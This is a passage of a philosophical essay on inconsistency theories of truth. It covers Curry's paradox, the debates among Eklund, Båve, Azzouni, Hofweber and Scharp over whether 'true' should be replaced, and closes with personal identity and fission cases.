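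Neither response helps with Curry's paradox, which doesn't use a contradiction or the word "not". Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then the number of stars is odd". The argument needs one new rule, conditional proof, which lets us conclude "if A, then B" when supposing A leads to B.

| Line | Statement | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is the sentence "If C is true, then the number of stars is odd". | The naming of C |
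| 2 | C is true if and only if the following holds: if C is true, then the number of stars is odd. | T-schema and 1 |
| 3 | Suppose that C is true. | Assumption |
| 4 | Then if C is true, the number of stars is odd. | Modus ponens, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | So the number of stars is odd. | Modus ponens, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | So if C is true, then the number of stars is odd. | Conditional proof, from 3 to 5 |
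| 7 | So C is true. | Modus ponens, from 2 and 6 |
| 8 | So the number of stars is odd. | Modus ponens, from 6 and 7 |

Line 5 still depends on the assumption that C is true, but line 8 depends on no assumptions. The argument uses line 3 twice, once to reach line 4 and again to reach line 5. A principle that logicians call "contraction" permits this double use. Dialetheists who think the liar argument is sound but don't want to believe everything usually block Curry's argument by rejecting either contraction or conditional proof.

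Båve notes that Curry's argument also requires a weaker logic than explosion does. Its principles hold in the standard relevance logics, which reject explosion because they require premises to be relevant to the conclusion. He uses "triviality theory" for the claim that every sentence can be derived using only principles that speakers are disposed to accept merely because they are competent. This differs from trivialism, the view that every sentence is true.

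An inconsistency theorist can reject the triviality theory by holding that every step of the liar argument is constitutive of meaning but that some step of Curry's argument, such as contraction, is not. But she would need a reason for the difference, and people find the steps of Curry's argument as hard to fault as those of the liar. Båve therefore thinks it natural to accept both theories or neither.

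### Would every sentence be true?

Soames objected that the view he found in Tarski makes every English sentence true. This objection assumes that constitutive principles are true, which Eklund and Båve deny. Eklund mentions that Hans Herzberger had interpreted Tarski in a broadly similar way to Soames in 1967.

Eklund adds that the position Soames describes undermines itself. If every sentence is true, it's hard to see any interesting sense in which the laws of logic hold or the T-schema is valid. And explosion seems valid only because we think contradictions cannot be true, so someone who accepts a contradiction and then uses explosion to show that everything is true has given up the reason for trusting explosion.

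Båve considers a more general version of the objection, which assumes that some property, usually taken to be truth, belongs to every sentence derivable from constitutive principles and never to both a sentence and its negation. If there were such a property, both theories would lead to contradiction, but he points out that a critic would have to show that their defenders are committed to its existence.

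This leaves what Eklund calls the problem of unsoundness. If competence disposes us to accept principles that lead to a contradiction, why don't our words have semantic values that make the contradiction true? Eklund answers by giving the law of non-contradiction enough weight that every acceptable assignment of semantic values makes some premise or step in each paradox incorrect.

But this answer needs more than the rule that semantic values make the constitutive principles as nearly correct as possible. Suppose that every predicate applied to everything, and that words such as "not", "if" and "every" produced only true sentences. Then every sentence would be true, including every instance of the T-schema and "No contradiction is true". Every rule of inference would be valid, because no rule could lead from a true sentence to an untrue one. If we consider only what speakers are disposed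 to accept, this absurd assignment fits perfectly, and every sensible assignment fits less well.

There are two ways to exclude the absurd assignment. The first is that Eklund allows the world to help fix reference, so "pig" may apply only to pigs because people were dealing with pigs when they used the word. The second is to take into account what speakers reject. People reject "Snow is black", and on the absurd assignment all such rejections are mistakes. Båve's version of the theory already includes a disposition to reject contradictions, and Eklund seems to need something like it too. Otherwise his account of reference gives no reason of its own to prefer an assignment on which some sentences are false.

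### Azzouni's trivial English

Some inconsistency theorists accept the conclusion that Soames thought absurd. In *Inconsistency and Replacement*, Eklund classes himself and Scharp as moderates, who deny that the inconsistency of "true" makes every sentence true or makes no sentence true. He contrasts them with Patterson, Azzouni, and Alexis and John Burgess, who are willing to draw such radical conclusions.

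Azzouni holds that every English sentence is true. According to Bueno (2007) in *Troubles with Trivialism*, Azzouni argues that English speakers can formulate the liar sentence and that the logic of English is classical, so every sentence follows. Bueno sees an advantage in this view, because ordinary people find nothing wrong with the steps of the paradox and Azzouni doesn't have to tell them that one of the steps is invalid.

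Azzouni does have to explain why it doesn't seem to anyone that every sentence is true. He says speakers don't know the semantic theory of their own language, just as they don't know its deep grammatical structure. Bueno replies that people mostly have no opinions about deep grammar and are comfortable admitting it, but they firmly deny that everything is true. If Azzouni is right, they are making an enormous mistake about something they have considered, and ignorance of semantics doesn't explain how.

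Bueno also uses the history of logic to argue that ignorance of an inconsistency cannot explain why people draw some conclusions and not others. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a system of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. The negation of every result he derived also followed from the system, but he derived only the results he wanted. When Russell told him about the inconsistency, he tried to repair the system and did not start deriving everything else. Since Frege was equally selective before and after he knew, ignorance cannot explain why he was selective.

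Azzouni's remedy is to translate the useful part of English into a consistent, regimented language with classical logic. Bueno objects that this leaves out the inconsistent part, which is what we wanted to understand. He sketches an alternative called compartmentalisation, in which we keep classical logic but specify the context in which each rule applies, and never use contradictory premises together. Keeping contradictory premises apart would stop explosion but not Curry's argument, which has no contradictory premises, so the restrictions on context would have to block it.

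Hofweber (2010), in *Inferential Role and the Ideal of Deductive Logic*, argues that Azzouni cannot even recommend a new language. If Curry's argument establishes its conclusion, a person reasoning in English can prove both that we should change our language and that we should not, so she has no rational way to decide.

Hofweber rejects the reply that the argument shows only that the sentence "We should not change our language" is true in English, and not that we should leave our language unchanged. He answers that a deductive argument establishes how things are, not merely which sentences are true. If Azzouni forbids the step from "'S' is true" to S, he is rejecting one of the rules the paradox uses, which is how ordinary solutions to it begin. He also can't confine the problem to English, because a person could think that if this very thought is true then Santa exists, and reason from it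 in the same way without using words.

Azzouni (2013), in *Inconsistency in natural languages*, defends trivialism against Hofweber and offers an argument for it that makes no contentious empirical assumptions about words such as "and" and "or". Even if trivialism withstands these objections, the moderates have no reason to adopt it. Azzouni derives triviality by treating the rules in the paradoxes as valid, whereas the moderates claim only that competence disposes us to follow them.

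### What keeps ordinary use in order

The moderates still have to explain why people don't accept everything. Gupta and Belnap raised this problem for Chihara. By Curry's argument, any statement follows from the conventions that Chihara said give "true" its meaning, so they objected that his view could not account for the everyday sentences in which people use the word without difficulty. Eklund thinks Wright had roughly the same worry when he argued that inconsistent rules could not govern any practice.

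This is Eklund's problem of discipline. His answer, that ordinary sentences have the same truth value on every acceptable assignment, assumes that speakers implicitly grasp how to make the constitutive principles as nearly correct as possible. That is a demanding assumption, since philosophers who have spent years on the question cannot agree how to do it. A more modest version seems to be enough. To decide whether "Snow is white" is true, a speaker needs only to look at some snow and apply the instance of the T-schema for that sentence. She does not have to compare assignments or reason about L or C. This explains why the inconsistency does not disrupt ordinary conversation, but not what happens when somebody shows her Curry's argument.

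Paul Horwich has argued that nobody could be disposed to accept every sentence. According to Båve, Horwich claims that a word with the rules for "tonk" would give us this disposition, and that this is inconsistent with what acceptance is. To accept a sentence is, roughly, to rely on it as a premise when working out what to believe and do. Someone who accepted that the train leaves at noon, that it does not, and everything else would have no more reason to go to the station than to stay home.

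Båve agrees that nobody could accept every sentence, but holds that a speaker could still have dispositions which, if exercised in exactly the right order, would lead her to accept any given sentence. A person might be disposed to start the next chapter whenever she finishes one, but she eventually falls asleep. Similarly, the disposition to accept an arbitrary sentence consists of many smaller dispositions that a speaker exercises every day, but something always interferes before they lead her to that sentence. Båve allows that "tonk" may be impossible to use, because it leads to any sentence in two quick steps.

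The consequences of constitutive principles need not themselves be constitutive. Båve calls a sentence "meaning-entailed" if we can derive it using only constitutive principles. Suppose competence with one word requires a disposition to accept sentence A, and competence with another requires a disposition to infer sentence B from A. There may still be no word that a person must be disposed to accept B in order to understand. Someone who suspends judgment about the number of stars shows no misunderstanding of "true", "if" or "star". On the triviality theory, every sentence is meaning-entailed, but saying so only restates the theory.

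Båve therefore still has to explain why the negation of a contradiction, such as "It is not the case that snow is white and snow is not white", seems to have a special connection with meaning. It is not constitutive, because a speaker has to combine her understanding of "and" with her understanding of "not" to see that it is correct. Calling it meaning-entailed would not explain the connection, since every sentence is meaning-entailed. Båve observes that we accept it partly because we recognise its structure, whereas Curry's argument works equally well with any sentence as its conclusion.

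Båve therefore defines an intermediate status, which a sentence has if we can derive it from constitutive principles and every such derivation either contains redundant steps or depends on the sentence's structure or content. Taken strictly, this definition seems to exclude the negations of contradictions as well, because each of them also has a Curry derivation that has no redundant steps and does not depend on its structure or content. It would be better to require only that at least one derivation without redundant steps depends on the sentence's structure or content. With that change, Båve can use the notion as he intended, including to explain how we can know logical truths without evidence.

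### Why nobody concludes that the number of stars is odd

On Båve's theory, competence both attracts us to each step of the liar argument and leads us to reject the contradiction at the end. He suggests that we reject the contradiction instead of suspending judgment because seeing that it is wrong takes less reasoning than deriving it. Since we never accept the contradiction, we can't use it as a premise to infer everything by explosion.

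This assumes that people reject contradictions, but some psychologists have reported that they often don't. Båve discusses a 1999 paper by Peng and Nisbett, in which people assented to sentences of the form "p and not p". He replies that they clearly understood the repeated words differently in the two halves, as people do when they say that a film was good and also wasn't. He thinks the researchers overlooked this explanation, and he makes the same complaint about every other study of this kind that he has come across. His explanation is plausible, but he does not test it.

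When Curry's argument has an absurd conclusion, such as "Pigs can fly", it is easy to explain why a speaker doesn't accept it, since she already rejects that sentence. A neutral conclusion is harder. Suppose the argument concludes that the number of stars is odd, and she has no opinion about that. She finds every step compelling, and none of her beliefs conflicts with the conclusion, yet she does not come to believe it. Båve has to explain what inhibits her.

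Gupta and Belnap thought that a view like Chihara's would need some notion of reasonable inference to rule out such arguments, and that this notion would be at least as complicated as a consistent account of truth. If so, Chihara could no longer claim that his account is simpler than its rivals.

Båve answers that every theorist has this problem. Whatever we think about meaning, competent speakers are disposed to follow the rules that Curry's argument uses. Anyone who accepts each step of an argument would normally accept the conclusion, so every theorist has to explain why people don't do so here. The triviality theory adds only that speakers need these dispositions to understand the words.

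He also argues that his theory explains more than a rival on which competence involves only consistent principles. Speakers accept the steps one at a time and object only when they look at the argument as a whole. Since one step must be faulty, their refusal of the conclusion might seem to favor the rival, but if their competence were detecting the fault, we would expect them to balk at the faulty step. That they don't is good evidence that what attracts us to the steps is different from what makes us refuse the conclusion, though it doesn't show that the attraction comes from competence.

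Båve doubts that people usually resist the argument because they notice it would prove anything. When he put it to non-philosophers, they tended to reply that sentences on paper have nothing to do with stars, or that one can't prove something about stars by reasoning about such a sentence. He suspects that even those who complain that the argument proves too much had already found it unconvincing. He proposes that people vaguely sense that the conclusion is arbitrary before they can explain why, and that this sense keeps them from accepting it.

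This is speculation, as Båve says, and his evidence is informal. He does not report how many people he asked, what he asked them, or how they reacted to any other argument. Their replies also fit a different explanation. Perhaps an ordinary belief about astronomy stops them, namely that nobody can find out about the stars without looking at the sky. One could test this by replacing the stars with an unsolved problem in arithmetic, such as whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. People expect to settle such problems by pure reasoning, so no such belief would get in the way, but the conclusion would be just as arbitrary.

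Båve stresses that his defence of the theory doesn't depend on this proposal, and he is right that a missing explanation doesn't count against the theory in particular if its rivals lack one too. But the theory then explains less than its supporters might hope. It explains why speakers find each step attractive, but it needs some further mechanism to explain why they refuse the conclusion, and a rival theory could also use that mechanism.

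### Ought they to accept everything?

Even if something stops speakers from concluding that the number of stars is odd, we can still ask whether they are right to stop. Hawthorn's complaint that Chihara's conventions would justify calling any sentence both true and not true raises this kind of question, and Båve thinks Gupta and Belnap may have meant something similar.

The simplest reply is that constitutive principles have no authority. If being constitutive is only a matter of what competence disposes people to accept, nothing follows about what they ought to accept. Båve instead grants, for the sake of argument, that every constitutive rule is rational, and tries to show that speakers still need not accept everything. On his definition, a rule of inference is rational if and only if the following holds for every instance. If a person

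- rationally accepts the premises,
- consciously considers the premises and the conclusion, and
- has no defeaters against the premises or against inferring the conclusion from them,

then she ought to accept the conclusion.

A defeater is something like a reason not to accept something. Suppose someone believes that if the lights are on, the shop is open. She sees the lights on but then finds the door locked. The locked door is a defeater, so even though modus ponens is a rational rule, she should give up one of her premises rather than conclude that the shop is open. With Curry's argument, the defeater would be a reason to think that this way of reasoning is unreliable. The definition parallels Båve's account of constitutive rules, with defeaters in place of inhibiting factors.

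It is less clear when the defeater takes effect, and Båve doesn't settle this. A reader who has just reached line 8 may not have noticed that a similar argument would prove that the number of stars is even. If she has to be aware of a defeater for it to count, she ought for the moment to believe that the number of stars is odd. If a fact she has not noticed can be a defeater, she never ought to believe this, but she may be unable to tell which of her ordinary inferences she ought to make.

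Another reason to prefer the simplest reply is that it grants nothing about rationality. If an inconsistency theorist grants that every constitutive rule is rational, the rules for "Boche" cause the same difficulty here as they did for Scharp's account of entitlement.

Eklund compares speakers to people who have made promises they cannot all keep, which helps address the worry about explosion. Someone who has promised to spend Friday evening with each of two friends in different cities will have to let one of them down, but nobody would conclude that she is therefore obliged to do something unrelated, such as paint a stranger's fence. In *Replacing Truth?* (2014), however, Eklund warns that he would put no theoretical weight on such talk of obligations.

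The comparison works less well for Curry's argument. The friends' claims conflict, but a person who follows Curry's argument to a neutral conclusion faces no conflict yet, since she could meet every demand by believing that the number of stars is odd. A closer parallel would be a series of conditional promises that are each harmless but together require her to paint the fence. We might say that she never meant her promises to cover this case, or that the absurd result releases her. Either way, we treat the promises as having exceptions, just as Båve's defeaters create exceptions to rules.

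### Rules that hold only in general

Hofweber agrees that the rules have exceptions but thinks this makes an inconsistency theory unnecessary. He compares the rules to the sentence "Bears are dangerous", which can mean that every bear is dangerous, which is false, or that bears in general are, which is true. Someone who learns that there is a bear in the hallway is entitled to conclude that she is in danger. If she then learns that it is a declawed polar bear cub, she loses that entitlement, although she did have it before.

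We can understand "Instances of this rule preserve truth" in the same two ways. A rule is strictly valid if every instance preserves truth, and generically valid if its instances in general do. Hofweber holds that the rules of classical logic are generically valid, and so are the rules that take us from S to "'S' is true" and back. Someone who works through Curry's argument is entitled to its conclusion until she realises that the same reasoning would support any other conclusion.

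Hofweber thinks this explains two things that ordinary solutions to the paradoxes leave puzzling. One is that the paradoxes do no harm outside philosophy. No engineer has ever used Curry's argument to calculate a plane's takeoff speed. The other is that mathematicians are entitled to rely on classical logic. If one of its rules were simply invalid, they would not be entitled to use it just because it causes no trouble in mathematics. Similarly, the inference from "She is American" to "She likes hamburgers" doesn't entitle Hofweber to believe that any student in his class likes hamburgers, even if they all happen to.

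Eklund could reply that calling "Snow is white" true doesn't rely on the faulty instances of the T-schema, because the instance for that sentence is true and independent of them. Hofweber objects instead that Eklund's theory explains why the steps attract us but needs an ordinary solution to identify which is wrong, and then inherits that solution's problems. One of these is revenge, where each proposed solution tends to provide the vocabulary for a new paradox. For example, a solution on which sentences are true only on some level of a hierarchy lets us form the sentence "This sentence is not true on any level."

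Hofweber probably faces this question too. He thinks that an argument can have true premises, follow valid rules and still have a false conclusion. If Curry's argument is like this, some step in it leads from a truth to an untruth, and we can ask which one. That the rule holds in general doesn't settle this, just as "Bears are dangerous" doesn't settle whether a particular bear is a cub. He might fairly reply that we can reason well without a list of exceptions, but Eklund can give the same reply.

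Hofweber's account of entitlement also has the surprising consequence that Curry's argument entitles a person to the highest degree to believe that Santa exists, or that the number of stars is odd, until she notices that it would prove anything. This is because the argument has no premises that depend on evidence. Båve's informal interviews suggest that people find the argument worthless before they notice this problem. That makes Hofweber's account a less natural description of how people reason, though it doesn't refute him, since people can fail to believe what they are entitled to believe.

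Still, Hofweber's proposal is a serious threat to the inconsistency theory. If competence with "true" requires only accepting that the T-schema holds in general, then the principles that competent speakers accept can all be true together, just as bears can be dangerous although some cubs are harmless. English would then be consistent even by Eklund's definition. But the way people react to exceptions counts against the proposal. Nobody is puzzled to hear that some cubs are harmless, whereas people who meet the liar paradox for the first time look for a trick, and hardly anyone says that of course the T-schema has exceptions. Hofweber blames the puzzlement on philosophers' mistaken view that valid rules must be strictly valid, but people who have never heard of that view seem to be puzzled too.

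## Can one keep using a word known to be inconsistent?

Eklund's main claim about "true" is that some of its meaning-constitutive principles are not true, so he states the claim with the word he finds defective. He uses the word again to explain what it refers to, saying that its semantic value is whatever makes its principles as nearly true as possible. Some critics think he can't do this consistently, while others think he can but that a theorist ought to find a better word.

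### The theory's own use of "true"

Eklund's rule for finding the semantic value of "true" looks circular. We are supposed to compare candidates by how many principles each would make true, but until we have chosen one, it is unclear what counts as making a principle true. Eklund mentions that Alexis Burgess takes this worry seriously and replies to it. The circularity is probably harmless in most cases. A candidate on which "Snow is white" is not true scores badly whichever candidate we use to count, so we would be unable to choose only if two candidates each scored best by their own count.

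Beall and Priest charge that Eklund is "out of the game" because he defends no particular theory of truth. Eklund answers that his explanation of why the paradox arises is neutral among the competing theories. But he also claims that some instances of the T-schema are untrue, and that claim is harder to keep neutral.

If we keep classical logic, Eklund doesn't need a theory of truth to reject the instance of the T-schema for L. That instance leads to "L is true if and only if L is not true", which has the form "A if and only if not A". Classical logic refutes every sentence of that form, whatever "true" means, so a classical logician can deny the instance without calling it untrue. This doesn't help someone who follows Kripke and treats L as neither true nor false, because on that theory neither the instance nor its denial is true. So the content of Eklund's claim does vary with the theory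 of truth, even if his explanation of why people accept the faulty principle does not.

Scharp advised that on discovering an inconsistent concept, "one should stop employing it if one can" (quoted in Båve's *On Using Inconsistent Expressions*), because we should avoid incompatible commitments where possible. He did not explain how merely using a word could commit a speaker to its principles, but Båve gives an argument that it does.

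### Båve's argument for giving up "true"

Båve thinks the inconsistency theory has good support. But he argues that if it is right, any theory is inconsistent if it uses "true" in its ordinary sense and contains the logical words needed to derive the liar contradiction. Almost all inconsistency theorists use "true" in that sense.

He begins with logical words. Suppose a theorist announces that "and", "or" and "not" have their classical meanings in her theory, and a critic shows that the theory leads to an absurd conclusion by classical logic. She can't defend herself by pointing out that she never wrote down the rule the critic used. By choosing the classical meanings, she committed herself to the classical rules, and rejecting one of them would only make her position inconsistent. Similarly, a person who calls Tom a bachelor, in the ordinary sense, is committed to Tom's being unmarried even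 if he denies it. Båve sees no relevant difference between these words and "true", so he concludes:

1. If certain principles determine a word's meaning, a theorist who uses the word and intends it to have that meaning is committed to those principles.
2. According to the inconsistency theory, the T-schema helps to determine the ordinary meaning of "true".
3. So an inconsistency theorist who uses "true" in its ordinary sense is committed to every instance of the T-schema.
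4. Her theory implicitly contains these instances, so it entails a contradiction.

People are committed to what they assert even when it is false, so Båve can hold that his opponents are committed to the T-schema without accepting it himself. He avoids the commitment by not using the word "true".

An inconsistency theorist might reply that giving "not" its classical meaning only makes the classical rules its meaning-constitutive principles, and that some of these may be untrue. Båve grants that this is consistent, but he thinks it is irrational to want one's words understood by principles one believes to be false. Intuitionists, for example, reject some laws of classical logic, so an intuitionist who thought that the English word "not" had classical constitutive principles should give "not" a different meaning in her own theory.

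The theorist could also reply that "true", as she uses it, stands for whatever property comes closest to satisfying the T-schema. Båve objects that this changes the meaning of the word. If "true" were defined that way, a speaker could reject the instance for L without seeming to misunderstand anything. She would even show that she understood the word if she gave the contradiction as her reason.

The analogy with logical words is weaker than Båve suggests. A theorist who declares her logic classical normally tells us which inferences are valid in her theory, but using "true" in its ordinary sense does not tell us that the T-schema is valid, at least if Eklund is right that a competent speaker can reject a principle for a good reason. Eklund can also deny step 4, because what a theory entails may depend on the semantic values of its words and not on what competence disposes people to accept.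 Båve deliberately avoids relying on any particular account of entailment, so he has no quick answer. Once he grants that his opponent may be consistent but irrational, we also need to know whether she would gain anything by keeping the word.

Båve also denies that "true" has a semantic value. Suppose a mathematician stipulates that τ is the number satisfying certain conditions, but no number can satisfy them all. A number that met all but one of the conditions would still not be τ, so τ refers to nothing. Båve thinks "electron" is different because a physicist can reject almost any single claim about electrons and still understand the word, provided she accepts enough of the others. But according to the inconsistency theory, understanding "true" requires a disposition to accept every instance of the T-schema. Båve concludes that "true" is like τ, so Lewis's account of theoretical terms does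 not apply to it.

Båve's verdict about τ seems right, but nobody has ever used τ for anything. Suppose builders had used it for centuries, relying only on conditions that a certain number does meet, and their roofs had stayed up. It would be less obvious that τ had never referred to that number. Båve could reply as he does to the example of Frege, who seems to have been talking about sets although his axioms for them were inconsistent. Båve says that if the axioms were strictly constitutive of the word "set", the word had no semantic value, and if they were not, the example is irrelevant. He could dismiss any example this way, so the reply gives us no reason to accept his view.

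Båve thinks we could do without "true" in philosophy. Deflationists hold that the word's only important theoretical role is to let us say more than we otherwise could, as in "Everything the witness said is true." Without the word, we could say that for every p, if the witness said that p, then p. Logicians could describe valid arguments in terms of which sentences it is correct to accept and reject. Båve would not change everyday speech, where the inconsistency does no harm.

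But we would have to give up other words too. Båve can't say that there is no property of truth, because that would be using "true". It also seems to be part of the meaning of "property" that a thing has the property of being F if and only if it is F. So if there is no property of truth, then no sentence has it, and no sentence is true, which is absurd. This principle about properties also leads to a contradiction when applied to the property of being a property that does not have itself. Båve therefore gives up "property" as well.

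If Eklund is right about vague words, the list becomes much longer. By Båve's reasoning, no consistent theory could use "tall", "red" or "child". The same is probably true of "competent" and "accept", which Båve needs to state the inconsistency theory. Someone who accepts Eklund's account of vagueness therefore has a strong reason to think Båve's argument is flawed.

### Why every solution seems to fail somewhere

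A theorist who keeps using "true" still has to account for the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", and every proposal seems to have a consequence that is hard to believe. We can avoid a contradiction by holding that the sentence is neither true nor false. But the same solution produces a contradiction when applied to L, the sentence "L is not true". If L is neither true nor false, then it is not true, and that is enough to make it true. Philosophers call L a strengthened liar, and it is the simplest case of revenge.

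Scharp shows how revenge affects theories that keep classical logic. These theories usually include one half of the T-schema: if "S" is true, then S. For L, this becomes "If L is true, then L is not true." In classical logic, "if A, then not A" is equivalent to "not A", so this instance is equivalent to "L is not true", which is L itself. If logically equivalent sentences have the same status, anyone who holds that L is not true must also hold that this instance, which is part of her own theory, is not true. Scharp considers such a theory self-refuting, so he gives up the assumption that valid arguments always preserve truth.

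Other theorists reply that the troublesome notion can be expressed only in a richer language than ours. Priest takes this as an argument for dialetheism, which he thinks avoids the problem. Eklund asks why the reply should be embarrassing, since he sees little reason to believe that English can express every property. But a theorist may seem to have already expressed the notion while stating her theory in English, or it may just seem obvious that English can express it.

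Eklund answers these objections with the idea of misfiring. A word misfires if its semantic value does not make its meaning-constitutive principles true. "Resident" misfires in the imaginary village because no set of people fits both its principles. If the principles for "true", "not" and the other words in the liar argument conflict, at least some of these words must misfire. A solution that gives intuitively acceptable values to some of them will give strange values to others. So on Eklund's view, we should expect every solution to leave some principle unmet.

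He compares this with a problem about vagueness. Many people can't believe that one grain separates the heaps from the non-heaps, so some theorists add a class of borderline piles. But then one grain separates the heaps from the borderline piles, which is no easier to believe. He thinks that if tolerance is constitutive of "heap", no choice of semantic value can get rid of this kind of problem.

Eklund calls a property expressible in a language if some word in the language actually expresses it. He calls it quasi-expressible if some word aims to express it and, if it fails, fails because it misfires. Kripke's theory, for instance, does not allow a predicate that applies to exactly the sentences that are not true, including L. Kripke's followers can say that "not true" aims to express this property but fails, which would explain why English seems to have a word for it. Eklund admits that some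 of the words in this explanation will misfire too. He adds that dialetheists also have trouble with a sentence that describes itself as *only* untrue.

In *Inconsistency and Replacement*, Eklund treats revenge as evidence for the inconsistency theory, since the theory explains why every solution is unsatisfying. It does explain this better than a theory on which the right solution would satisfy every principle. But someone whose theory implied that "Snow is white" is not true could also blame that result on misfiring. Eklund would reply that this excuse works only if the theory comes as close as possible to satisfying our principles, but to apply that test he again needs a measure of closeness, which he doesn't have.

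Scharp dislikes it when theorists excuse the odd parts of their theories as "just the lesson of the liar". He thinks the liar paradox has no lesson about logic or language in general. He compares it to cracks in the underside of a bridge, which show only that the bridge may not work well in certain situations.

### When is a word worth replacing?

People can keep using a word they know to be inconsistent if their uses of it are undemanding enough. Eklund agrees with Scharp that philosophers should ask whether their concepts are the best ones for their purposes. Physicists do not restrict themselves to everyday concepts, and philosophers would be too optimistic to think they already have the concepts they need. But Eklund doubts that inconsistency alone shows that a concept needs replacing.

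One reason is that using an inconsistent concept does not require inconsistent beliefs. On Eklund's account, competence requires only a disposition to accept the constitutive principles, not belief in them, and a speaker can override that disposition. An inconsistent concept may also be more efficient than a consistent one. The T-schema and classical logic are simple, and any consistent set of principles would probably be more complicated. If the simple rules fail only in special situations, they may be better for practical purposes than cumbersome rules that never fail. Eklund concedes that a proper argument would have to compare the rules in detail. The efficiency argument also works best if the mind actually uses these rules to process language, which is not how Eklund understands them.

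Linguists, too, may need the old concept. Many describe the meanings of sentences in terms of truth conditions, and they often justify this by saying that speakers tacitly know these conditions. If so, the theory has to use a concept of truth that speakers already have, because a newly invented one would not describe what they know. A linguist can describe a defective concept without relying on it, just as we can report that Ann thinks her neighbour is a witch without believing in witches. Båve is stricter about what counts as using a word. When Ludwig writes that "L is not true" means that L is not true, Båve counts the second "true" as a use, even though it comes after "means that".

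Eklund also distinguishes between what we should do now and what an ideal theory would look like. We can reasonably keep using "true" today even if an ideal theory would not contain our concept of truth. Such a theory might instead contain a consistent concept that stands for the same property.

Scharp objects more specifically to Eklund's use of "true" to explain how sentences get their truth conditions. Scharp thinks that a word can serve this purpose only if we can always infer "'S' is true" from S and S from "'S' is true", and the liar paradox shows that one of these inferences sometimes fails. Eklund replies that this is a problem for nearly everyone, because no single predicate can allow both inferences in classical logic. Scharp's solution is to use two new concepts, ascending truth and descending truth, each of which allows one of the inferences.

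Eklund suspects that this mainly helps people who use "'S' is true" to decide whether to assert S, since they need to be able to infer S from it. Someone who wants to know which sentences are true because she is interested in how language represents the world may not need both inferences. *Irreplaceable truth* (2024) goes further and argues that Scharp's new concepts are inadequate for the tasks he gives them.

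By 2018 Scharp's position was less strict than his early advice suggests. In his replies to critics, he says that inconsistency alone is not enough reason to replace a concept. One also has to show that the inconsistency prevents the concept from doing one of its jobs, and that the replacements can do that job. He thinks "true" meets this test in semantics, because a standard theory of truth conditions for "true" implies that "true" applies to L if and only if it doesn't. He sees no need to replace it in ordinary communication. *Revising Inconsistent Concepts* similarly concludes that we should replace an inconsistent concept when it paralyses valuable projects.

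Scharp also thinks the number of conflicts matters. Some claims are so basic that we can make them without defending them, while others, such as contradictions, would need an extraordinary justification. He describes an inconsistent concept as opening a wormhole from the first group to the second. People can avoid a few wormholes, but if there are many, it becomes unclear what anyone is entitled to claim.

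The number of conflicts that matter depends on what a person is doing. Kripke pointed out that many, probably most, of our ordinary statements about truth could turn out to be paradoxical in unlucky circumstances. For example, someone who writes "The sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is false" creates a paradox if that is the only sentence on the blackboard in room 101. A witness or an engineer has to deal only with the conflicts that actually come up, which are very rare, but a semantic theory is supposed to cover everything people could say, so even conflicts that never come up are a problem for it. Scharp argues that restricting the theory to sentences that could not become paradoxical would leave out far too much.

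Whether to keep an inconsistent word depends on what people use it for and how often its principles conflict in that use. Only 3 of the village's 100 home-owners vote elsewhere, so the village can keep using "resident" to decide whom to invite to the summer fair. But if only residents may vote on closing a road, and the vote is close, those 3 could decide the result, so the village needs a clearer rule for voting. If 60 of the owners voted elsewhere, using the word would cause arguments even over the invitations.

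## Are human value terms inconsistent in this sense?

People seldom have to decide whether a liar sentence is true, but they decide all the time who is responsible for an accident and whether a division of money is fair. If the principles for such words conflict, the conflicts may affect ordinary decisions as well as the work of logicians. But people can argue endlessly about a word that is not inconsistent in Eklund's sense. To show that a value term is inconsistent, we would have to establish three things:

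1. Competence with the word disposes speakers to accept each of the principles.
2. The principles cannot all be true, at least in some situation that could arise.
3. Nothing more ordinary explains the conflict, such as an ambiguity, a disagreement between speakers or a false belief that many people share.

Suppose Ann spends six hours building a shed and Ben spends three, and the owner pays them £90 in total. If a fair division gives each worker the same amount, they get £45 each. If it pays every hour equally, Ann gets £60 and Ben gets £30. Both principles sound reasonable, but no division satisfies both. If Ben defends equal shares and Ann defends equal hourly pay, they merely disagree. If one person accepts both principles, she may be using "fair" in two senses, or she may hold two rules of thumb that she would willingly restrict. "Fair" would be inconsistent only if fully understanding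 the word required feeling inclined towards both principles. Ben may never have felt inclined to divide money by the hour, but nobody would conclude that he misunderstands the word.

### People who split in two

Eklund's best example outside truth and vagueness is personal identity. "Same person" is not a value term, but we rely on it when we decide whom to punish, who must keep a promise and whose future pain to dread.

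On one account, a later person is you if and only if she is psychologically continuous with you, which means roughly that her memories and character developed from yours. On another, she is you if and only if she has your body. Eklund argues that natural versions of both accounts lead to contradiction if people split. One such case is the woman whose brain the surgeons divided, but he mostly discusses a case involving lightning. Suppose lightning destroys the right half of a woman's body and the left half somehow lives on. We would say that she survived, just as we would of a tree. Now suppose instead that both halves live on as separate people, Lefty and Righty.

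1. If only Lefty had lived on, she would have been the original woman.
2. Whether Lefty is the original woman does not depend on what happened to Righty.
3. So Lefty is the original woman.
4. By the same reasoning, Righty is the original woman.
5. Two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other, so Lefty is Righty.
6. But Lefty and Righty are two different people.

Eklund calls the principle in line 2 the presumption of locality. Robert Nozick rejected it, using the example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers. Suppose a few members fled to Istanbul and went on meeting under the old name. They would have been the Vienna Circle if nobody else had stayed active. But if most members had regrouped in America, the American group would have been the Vienna Circle, even if nobody in Istanbul knew about it. Nozick thought the same might be true of people, so that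 a later person is you only if no one else continues you better.

Eklund answers with a story from Mark Johnston. A machine copies a dying patient's mind into one body, then starts making a better copy in a second. The man in the first body thinks, "I am the patient," then sees what the machine is doing and switches it off. On Nozick's view, his thought is true only because of what he did afterwards, which is very hard to believe. Eklund admits that everyone has trouble with such cases. If Righty dies after a few moments, we want to say that Lefty is the original woman. That seems to imply that Lefty was the original woman during those moments because Righty was about to die.

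So the principles conflict, and since a single reader can find all of them attractive, the conflict is probably not just a disagreement between speakers. But they conflict only if people split. Eklund calls a claim a "meaning presupposition" of a word when the word's principles can all be true only if the claim is true. On his view, "same person" presupposes that people do not split. Since they don't, we can use the words without trouble.

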